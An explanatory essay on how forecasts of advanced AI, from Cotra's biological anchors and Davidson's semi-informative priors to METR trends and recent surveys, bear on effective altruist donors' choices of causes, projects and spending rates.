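# AI Timelines and Effective Altruist Giving: How Forecasts of Advanced AI Shape What Donors Fund and When

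## Why would a donor care when advanced AI arrives?

Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* divides this project into working out what helps most, using evidence and careful reasoning, and then acting on the answer. Many effective altruists expect artificial intelligence to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, but they disagree about when. An AI timeline is a person's estimate of that date. It matters to donors because grants take time to produce results. A grant that takes ten years to produce results is a poor use of money if the conditions it was planned for change in five.

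### The movement and its funders

Effective altruism grew out of an argument the philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. He reasoned that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. According to an AFP explainer in The Standard, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do, and two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can to ask people for at least 10% of their income. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who supports the movement, says its big causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk.

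AI falls under catastrophic risk, the area where the effective altruism movement's longtermists have had the most influence. Longtermists believe that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. They worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They consider AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, one of the main ways either could happen.

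The movement's main grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It had given away $7 billion by September 2026, most of it from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*) and works through Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, which still specialises in global health, and separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Giving What We Can has almost 11,500 signatories, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). Smaller grantmakers that cover AI risk, pandemics or the movement's infrastructure include Longview Philanthropy, the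 Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures (*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*).

A much larger sum may come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Its seven co-founders have promised 80% of their shares to charity, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's November 2026 stock-market debut, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reports that the promise is not legally binding and that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their own shares before spring. It is also unclear how much will reach effective altruist causes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, signed the Giving What We Can pledge as a student in 2010 but says he is not part of the movement.

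### How effective altruists compare causes

Cari Tuna considers the choice of cause a donor's most important decision, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free*. Cause prioritisation means trying to make that choice by comparing how much good an extra dollar does in each problem area. The usual method uses three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be without the problem. Neglectedness is how little money and work it already attracts. Solvability, which many writers call tractability, is how much of it extra effort would remove.

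These are more than a checklist, because with careful definitions they multiply to the quantity a donor wants. The careers charity behind 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits the framework to Coefficient Giving and sets it out roughly as follows:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage rise in resources) × (percentage rise in resources ÷ extra dollar)

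The middle terms cancel. The last factor is neglectedness. An extra $1 million raises spending by 10% in a field that has $10 million a year, but by only 0.1% in a field that has $1 billion. Percentages matter because of diminishing returns. Early funders take the best opportunities, so, by the rule of thumb in 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a problem with ten times the resources of another of similar scale is roughly ten times harder to make progress on.

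Lead poisoning is an example of the method. Coefficient Giving (2025) attributes around 1 million deaths a year to it, about as many as malaria or tuberculosis causes, but philanthropists were spending only $10 million to $15 million a year on it. There was also evidence that it could be reduced. After food regulators in Bangladesh acted on lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found blood lead levels roughly 30% lower. Coefficient Giving brought together twelve partners, who committed over $125 million.

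AI is a harder case because no follow-up study can measure a fall in the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. 80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest factor to score because it requires anticipating the future. The charity also has no general way to handle problems that will receive much more effort later than they do now. The total effort that AI receives as a problem will depend partly on how many years are left before advanced AI arrives.

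### Which event is the forecast about?

People who ask when "advanced AI" will arrive may have quite different events in mind. Open Philanthropy's term "transformative AI" means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) also gave a more concrete definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to cause a transition on that scale. It could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. Or it could take the form of surveillance, weapons or other AI-centred technology powerful enough to drive the transition directly.

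Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary, so a forecast of AGI means little unless the reader knows which definition the forecaster used. Some surveys instead use the term "high-level machine intelligence" for AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress that begins once AI systems do most AI research themselves.

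Two forecasters can expect the same events and still give dates for advanced AI that are eight years apart. Suppose both expect AI systems to take over most AI research in 2030, a laboratory to have AGI in 2032, and the economy to have changed by 2038 as much as it did with the spread of steam power. One says "2030" because she is dating the start of an intelligence explosion, and the other says "2038" because he is waiting for the transformation to show in how people live.

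Transformative AI could also arrive before AGI. Karnofsky meant it to be the less restrictive idea, and his examples include systems that lack many human abilities but can read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technological progress dramatically. His colleague Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

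A donor therefore has to decide which event matters for the grant they are considering. Training human researchers loses value when AI can do their research, which may happen early in the sequence. The value of a programme that raises poor families' incomes depends much more on when the wider economy changes.

### A timeline is a distribution

Nobody can responsibly give a single year, so a timeline is better understood as a probability distribution, with some chance for 2028, some for 2029, and so on, and some left over for "much later" or "never". The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The lower and upper quartiles are the dates by which she gives it a 25% and a 75% chance. The tails are the small probabilities of arrival very soon or very late.

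We can also express the same beliefs as a hazard rate, the chance that AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. With a constant hazard of 10%, the chance that AI has still not arrived is 90% after one year, 81% after two (0.9 × 0.9), 53% after six and 48% after seven. It falls below one half during the seventh year, so the median is about seven years. The quartiles are a little under three years and a little over thirteen.

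| Constant yearly hazard | Median wait | Chance of arrival within 5 years | Chance of no arrival in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 10% | 67% |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 23% | 36% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 41% | 12% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 67% | 1% |

Under a constant hazard, the chance of advanced AI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, stays the same. If the median arrival date is seven years away now, it will still be seven years away after three years pass without AI. Few forecasters believe exactly this, since most expect the yearly chance to rise as systems improve or to fall if progress stalls, but it is a convenient baseline.

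A median forecast doesn't show how the probability is spread over time. Someone who thinks AI has a steady 10% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, puts the chance of arrival within five years at 41%. Someone else may expect a particular technical obstacle to last about five years, and so put only 10% on that period and most of the rest just after it. Both report a median of about seven years, but they disagree widely about whether a project that needs five years will finish before AI arrives.

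### What a donor might decide differently

Timelines affect whether a donor treats AI as a top cause. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He didn't say it was likely or give a median estimate. Still, he wrote that without this view AI would probably have been a focus area but would not have ranked as highly. Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, described the early reasoning to Smith as a bet on "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Berger at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Ten years into Karnofsky's twenty-year period, he wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people with short AGI timelines had predicted events much more accurately than he had.

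A nearer date can make AI a better or worse cause to fund. Less work will get done before a close deadline, which tends to make each extra contribution more valuable, but there may also be too little time for that contribution to succeed. The choice also depends on the donor's values. A donor who gives future generations little weight could accept a short timeline and still put malaria first.

A donor also has to choose a spending rate, the share of remaining capital to give away each year. The research group Convergence Analysis argues that "now or later" is too crude a choice, because a donor can spend any fraction each year and "later" can mean months or millennia. Its list of questions about the timing of longtermist work and donations includes when the windows of opportunity for working on a problem will open and close. For example, the window for preventing a catastrophe closes when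 the catastrophe happens, and laws are hard to change once they pass. The sooner a window is likely to close, the stronger the case for spending before then.

A donor who thinks each dollar will achieve less in ten years may still prefer to wait if investment returns would more than make up the difference. Waiting also lets a donor benefit from what other people learn in the meantime. Short timelines reduce both benefits because they leave fewer years to earn and learn. An expected influx of money from other donors can also be a reason to give sooner. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how Jeff Kaufman, who works on pathogen detection, reasoned in December 2025 that if a great deal of money was about to reach the charities he cared about, his own would do more good before it arrived.

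Timelines affect even donors who have no interest in AI safety, because they bear on which projects to fund within a cause. A malaria net lasts about two years. Developing a new vaccine can take far longer, and a donor who expects AI to transform medicine in the meantime has to ask what the vaccine project will add. Within AI safety, the same question often concerns field-building, which is spending on people, organisations and knowledge that increases what the field can do later. Convergence Analysis suggests that donors who expect a window of opportunity to close soon should favour investments and movement-building that pay off within a few years.

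### The training programme

A programme that trains researchers might produce nothing useful for five years and then deliver its whole benefit at once. Suppose that benefit, the programme's face value, is 100, and the training is useless if AGI has already arrived. A donor who sees a 60% chance of AGI within five years expects a benefit of (1 − 0.6) × 100 = 40, while a donor who sees a 10% chance expects 90. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same each year until it arrives, these beliefs correspond to yearly chances of about 17% and 2%.

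Suppose both donors could instead fund a research project that costs the same and delivers a benefit of 60 this year. The donor with the short timeline should fund the research and the other should fund the training, even though they agree about the quality of both projects. The better choice changes at a 40% chance of AGI within five years, where the training is also worth 60.

The comparison depends as much on the assumption that AGI makes the training useless as on the forecast. If graduates keep half their value after AGI, perhaps because someone still has to direct and check the machines, the first donor's figure rises from 40 to 70 and the training becomes the better choice for both donors. But treating the payoff as a single event overstates the programme's value. With a constant 10% chance of AGI each year, a lump of 100 at the end of year five is worth 59. The same benefit spread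 evenly over years six to fifteen, as graduates work through their careers, is worth about 35.

MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, is a real example of such a programme. Berger recounts that Coefficient Giving first funded it in 2019, with $250,000, when it was a side project of some students and others around Stanford. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars and, by its own count, over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A donor who in 2019 had put 60% on AGI by 2024 would have wrongly discounted the grant's value by a large amount. But this is one success, picked out afterwards by its funder, and Berger discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December. He also quotes an old remark that people overestimate what can happen in one year and underestimate what can happen in five or ten, and wonders in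 a footnote how true that will remain as AI speeds up.

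## How did grantmakers' own models turn assumptions into a date?

Karnofsky's 2016 figure, at least a 10% chance within twenty years, was a judgement that gave readers who disagreed few numbers to dispute. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began building a team to set out its beliefs about AI in more detail. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) recalls an early summary of the hypotheses he and his colleagues wanted to test: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." "Soon" was about timelines, "fast" about how quickly AI would go from partly to fully capable, "big" about economic growth, and "bad" about catastrophe.

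The team modeled its work on GiveWell's public analyses of malaria nets. It wanted a thoughtful person who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff to be able to follow the reasoning and either accept it or point to the mistake. Carlsmith writes that the team knew most readers would never check this closely but thought it healthy to make checking possible. Critics later did check the best-known report, and found the number most responsible for putting its forecast off by a decade or more.

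### Borrowing a number from biology

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) would become affordable to build. She circulated the report as a draft and warned that it was not Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over a huge number of examples. Most of the work is arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, roughly single additions or multiplications). Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, how quickly better algorithms would lower that requirement, and how many FLOP the biggest developer could afford in each later year. Her forecast date is when that developer could first afford enough FLOP to train the model.

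Nobody knew the requirement, so she looked for comparable quantities in nature. The simplest of these "anchors" is a human upbringing. She assumed that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

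Cotra doubted that machines would learn so efficiently. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Human-made objects also tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. She therefore raised the median a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, and admitted that the size of the shift was somewhat arbitrary.

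She then ruled out compute requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar. That training cost about $1 million, and many companies could have spent far more if they had expected a transformative product. For the same reason, she lowered the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. These changes raised the lifetime median to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

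Cotra gave more weight to three anchors that start from the brain's running speed. They assume a model that performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times her figure for the brain, and has around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. For these she used a formula:

training FLOP = (FLOP per second of experience) × (seconds of experience per example) × (number of examples)

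The number of examples needed grows a little more slowly than the size of the model. With the exponent of about 0.8 that she used, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples. The middle term, the "horizon length", is roughly how much experience a model needs before it gets a useful signal about how well it did. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets that signal immediately, while one learning to master new skills over several months may not get it until the end of that period.

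In the medium-horizon case the typical example lasts 8.8 hours, or about 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds. With 10¹⁴ examples the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 10¹⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which matches Cotra's median. (She multiplied whole probability distributions, so this is a simplification.)

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP needed in 2020 | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Learning somewhat less efficient than a child's | 10²⁸ | 5% |
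| Short horizon | Brain-like model, examples of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like model, examples of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like model, examples of hours to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all ancestral animal brains did | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
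| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and it changes the answer by a factor of ten million. In one simple calculation, she assumed that a fixed share of the training goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She leaned towards long horizons when she began the project but was very unsure by the end.

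The genome anchor supposes that AI researchers might find a starting point as compact as the genome, since evolution searched over genomes of about 750 million bytes, which code for brains, rather than over whole brains. Cotra was sceptical. Mice have genomes about the size of ours, so if the idea were right, training a mouse-sized model to pick up new video games quickly should have cost only about $2.25 million, but researchers had tried to build such models and had not succeeded.

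### From computation to a yearly probability

Cotra supplied a spreadsheet that turns a requirement into a date and lets readers enter their own assumptions. Under the usual settings, the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the output of the leading economy, which grows by 3% a year. A dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so the largest run that year could use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years.

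Cotra's lifetime anchor sets the requirement at 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020. She expected better algorithms to halve it every 3.5 years, which brings it to about 3.7 × 10²⁷ by 2025, nine times what the budget for the largest training run could buy. More spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms together close this gap by a factor of about 2.3 a year, so the budget covers the requirement in late 2027. The same arithmetic gives the mid-2030s for the short-horizon median, with a requirement that halves every three years, and the early 2040s for the medium-horizon median if its requirement halves every two years.

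Each of these dates is only the middle of a wide distribution. For a given year Cotra asked how likely it was, under each anchor, that the affordable computation would be enough. She then took the weighted sum:

chance of arrival by a given year = sum over anchors of (weight × chance that the affordable FLOP are enough)

In a hypothetical year, the affordable amount of computation might be enough with 90% probability under the lifetime anchor, 80% under short horizon, 65% under genome, 50% under medium horizon, 15% under long horizon and 3% under evolution. With Cotra's weights, these contribute 4.5, 16, 6.5, 15, 2.3 and 0.3 percentage points, for a total of about 45%. If the total reaches 48% a year later, the hazard rate for that year is 3 of the remaining 55 points, or about 5.5%. Cotra gave a 10% probability to even the evolution anchor being too low, and assumed that transformative AI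 would not arrive this century in that case.

In 2020 her median was around 2050, and in August 2022 she moved it to about 2040. By then she had lowered her bar for transformation to a system that could automate AI research, and she thought it more likely that training on short-horizon tasks would be enough. Scott Alexander guesses in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that her timelines have since shortened again.

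### Does biology tell us anything about the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI takeover, thought the method was a mistake. A brain and a computer program might need very different amounts of computation to reach the same result, so one amount could not be worked out from the other. He also expected new ideas to overturn the calculation, just as no budget could have bought a working aeroplane in 1900 but a modest one could in 1920. In Alexander's paraphrase, Yudkowsky predicts that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI thirty years away.

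Karnofsky answered for Open Philanthropy in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), objecting that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made, about how developers would build transformative AI and how closely an overall timeline should follow the computation estimates. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him but still found the method useful. On this view, a donor should treat the model as a challenge to some extreme positions rather than read 2050 as a prediction. Someone who thinks transformative AI this century is nearly impossible, for instance, has to explain why even the computation of all animal evolution would not be enough, or why nobody will be able to afford the cheaper anchors.

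I find this a good defence of the far end of the distribution and a poor one of the near end.

A donor deciding in 2020 how urgently to act mostly needed to know how soon AI might come. Alexander notes that the report gave AI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as the median date that forecasters favoured by 2026.

Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He reasoned that if existing methods would not produce advanced AI until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones before then. Alexander judges this reasoning basically right. It allowed for AI to come early either because existing methods progressed quickly or because someone found a new paradigm. So far existing methods have progressed quickly, and no new paradigm has replaced them.

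Other critics questioned the evolution anchor. Cotra had multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by about 10²⁵ FLOP per second for all the animals alive at a given time, most of them about as simple as nematode worms. People sometimes treat the resulting 10⁴¹ FLOP as an upper bound, since evolution did produce intelligence. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that evolution also needed a world for the animals to live in, and that simulating one might take more computation than simulating their brains. Cotra had considered this and thought the model itself would probably require more computation than its environment, though she was not confident.

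Her broader answer was that evolution is wasteful. Animal populations are as large as their habitats allow, which is probably far larger than a search for intelligence needs, and an animal can fail to reproduce for reasons unrelated to its brain. By her figures, AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than evolution did in one second, yet the program was far more capable than a primitive jellyfish. She could have lowered the anchor for these reasons but left it unchanged, partly to allow for things she might have missed, such as the computation needed to simulate the animals' DNA.

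Who is right here makes little difference to the median date. The anchor has 10% of the weight, nearly all of it on late years. If Cotra had moved that 10% to "not this century", she would have lowered the chance of arrival by 2100 by at most ten percentage points and barely changed the chance by 2040. Alexander makes a similar point about the whole collection, noting that the forecast hardly changes if he keeps only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days.

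Another objection was that the bottleneck might be data, or something else Cotra did not measure. One reader of her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) replied that her framework could account for this, because anyone who expects data to be scarce can raise the compute requirement and have it fall at the rate data collection improves. The same reader compared the report to a climate model, and other forecasting methods to drawing a line through past temperatures. The comparison is generous, because climate modellers can test their equations against the weather. But the reader was right that critics could express most disagreements by changing an input, and several did.

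### Counting the years without AGI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, one of Cotra's colleagues, tried to forecast AGI from much less information. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began in earnest, and who learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI had not arrived. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

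He started from a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treated each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at the outset that every value of that chance was equally likely. Under the rule, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures, from 1956 to 2020, that is 1/66, and the chance of at least one success in the next 16 years is about 20%.

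Davidson thought this was too high, because the rule gives the very first year a 50% chance. Nobody in 1956 should have expected AGI by 1957 on the toss of a coin. So he let the first-year chance, f, vary. In the version he preferred, the chance of success next year after n failed years is

1 ÷ (1/f + n)

With f = ½, the formula is Laplace's rule again. With f = 1/300 and n = 64, it gives 1/364, or about 0.27%. The chance of no AGI over 16 years is the product of the yearly chances of failure, 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379, or about 95.8%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 4%.

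The 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only slightly, from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concluded that disappointment with AI so far is weak evidence against AGI soon, and that anyone whose estimate is below about 5% must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

The result depends almost entirely on f instead. Davidson chose f by looking at comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100. He also tried measuring trials in effort rather than years, so that each trial was a fixed percentage increase in either the total work done by AI researchers or the computation used for the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so this approach gave many more trials by 2036.

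| What counts as a trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson weighted these versions, set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Karnofsky's twenty-year period also ends in 2036, and his "10% or more" is close to Davidson's 8%, although Davidson was forecasting a more demanding event.

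A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to Davidson's report, called the approach useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" whose odds anyone could sensibly state. Davidson had anticipated this objection and answered that the trials are a convenience. A reader can ignore them and treat the formula as a spread of beliefs about how much total effort AGI will take. This resolves the mathematical problem, but f is still just as hard to choose, and Davidson called his own choices highly subjective.

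The method also leaves out most of what has happened since. Under the calendar-year rule, five more years without AGI lower the yearly chance of AGI from 1/364 to 1/369, regardless of what AI systems learned to do in those years. Davidson meant the result as a starting point to combine with other evidence. A donor who used the 8% on its own as a forecast would have ignored the most informative evidence available.

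### From partial to full automation

Anyone planning grants needs to know more than a single arrival date. It also matters how long the world will have AI that can do some important work but not all of it. Davidson addressed this question in his 2023 report *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, the team's main work on "AI fast". He kept Cotra's idea of a computation requirement and defined takeoff as the period between AI that could readily do about a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them.

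Cotra had treated spending and algorithmic progress as trends that continue regardless of what AI can do, but in Davidson's model they respond to it. Better AI earns more money, which pays for larger training runs, and it also does some of the research that improves chips and algorithms. A simplified case shows why progress speeds up towards the end. Suppose researchers divide their time evenly among many tasks and AI takes over some of them at negligible cost. When AI does 20% of the tasks, people can move to the remaining 80% and the work goes 1.25 times as fast. At 50% it goes twice as fast, and at 90% ten times as fast.

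The length of takeoff then depends on how much more computation full automation needs than partial automation, and on how fast effective computation grows. If full automation needs 10,000 times more and effective computation grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. If help from AI raises growth to a hundredfold a year, it lasts two. Davidson's central estimate was a few years, with substantial probability on both shorter and longer periods. A takeoff that short leaves little time to train people or set up institutions once AI has visibly begun to take over work. According to Astral Codex Ten, including the feedback from AI's help also brought the median date for AGI forward from 2053 to 2043.

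David Roodman, an economist on the staff, approached "AI big" without modelling computers. He fitted a curve to estimates of the size of the world economy over thousands of years. Growth has tended to speed up as the economy became larger, perhaps because more people with more resources have more ideas. If the growth rate rises in proportion to output raised to some power b, the curve, unlike an exponential one, reaches infinity at a definite date. The time left is 1/(b × the current growth rate). With growth of 3% a year, that is 33 years if b = 1 and 67 years if b = ½. Roodman's own fit put the date around the middle of this century. No economy can become infinite, so the result is better read as a sign that growth much faster than today's would fit the long historical pattern. It is weak evidence about timing, because world growth has not accelerated over the past half-century and the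 forecast depends on treating that as a pause.

### What the inputs did next

By 2025, forecasters could check Cotra's inputs against five years of data. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox reviewed Davidson's 2023 model by comparing it with Epoch AI's measurements. Most of his points also apply to Cotra's model. "Effective computation" here means the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers can use it.

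| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson expected | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Computation for the largest runs | about 2.8 times (implied by the other rows) | 3.6 times |
| Effective computation | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, so in 2020 Cotra more or less foresaw the enormous construction of data centres that followed. They did not include the possibility that companies would also lengthen training runs. Their largest error was on algorithms, which account for about three-quarters of the shortfall when measured in powers of ten.

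Differences in yearly growth compound, so the assumed rate can move the date by a decade. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and Cotra's medium-horizon median is 3 × 10³⁴, which is 11.5 powers of ten higher. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in almost 21 years, in 2041, while growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in about 11, in 2031. Cotra's actual median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow and gave a quarter of her weight to anchors that need far more computation.

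Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study. Hernandez and Brown had found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score at recognising images halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, which means algorithms became about 1.7 times as efficient each year. Cotra then lowered the rate, because researchers could aim directly at a fixed image-recognition test but not yet at transformative AI. The adjustment was in the wrong direction, but it explains only part of the error. With the study's own rate, the date in the calculation above would have been about 2037. Later research found that measured progress varies by a factor of ten depending on the task. It tends to be slow on easy tasks, as image recognition was by then, because researchers have already made the simple improvements.

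Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) noted that she had put most of her effort into the 2020 requirement and relatively little into prices, algorithms and spending. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the report was an elaborate way of restating the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms almost in passing. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about chips but right that a complicated model could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers.

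Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, got closer by reworking the inputs with two more years of data. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gives 2025 to 2040 as the most likely period for transformative AI, partly because he expected algorithms to improve faster. He also found a structural fault in Cotra's model, which used wide distributions for the computation requirement but single values for the rates at which prices fall and algorithms improve. Her final distribution therefore left out much of her uncertainty about the inputs she knew least about, and understated the chance of very early AI.

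More forecasters would not necessarily have helped. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* compares Cotra's inputs with those that superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-term questions, gave in a forecasting tournament. Their most consequential disagreement with Cotra was about how fast computation would get cheaper. The superforecasters gave reasons for caution, including physical limits and rare materials, but their forecasts for 2024 and 2030 already looked so far off that the post gives their later forecasts little weight.

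When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 for AGI. Alexander finds this encouraging for forecasting, since correcting a couple of numbers in an old model produces roughly the date that many people now expect. But agreement with current opinion is a weak test, because the corrected inputs come from the same rapid progress that changed people's minds, and nobody has yet observed how much computation AGI takes. Alexander also thinks the short-horizon anchor has already been ruled out, because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and still fall short of AGI. But Cotra's horizon measures how long a model waits for feedback in training, not how long a task takes a person, so this evidence may not rule the anchor out.

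## What do current forecasts say, and how accurate have earlier ones been?

Crox's 2030 date came from a corrected model, but most forecasters now either extrapolate from trends in AI capabilities or answer surveys. Their central estimates range from 2028 to 2050, partly because they are forecasting different events.

The trend forecasters cite most comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In March 2025 METR put the leading models' horizon at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's newest results,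 dated 20 November, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to The Information's account of them, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

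The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful for programming that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August the group said its timelines had shortened slightly again. A third author, Brendan Halstead, put 60% on an automated coder by January 2030.

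The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, using a much stricter definition of AGI. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the expert's median year is 2050.

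Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has two well-known questions on when general AI will arrive. In July 2026, the site's forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" system, which has to pass several tests of language, reasoning and game-playing, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which also has to assemble a complicated model car. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

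| Forecaster | When | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Lifland, in AI Productivity | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
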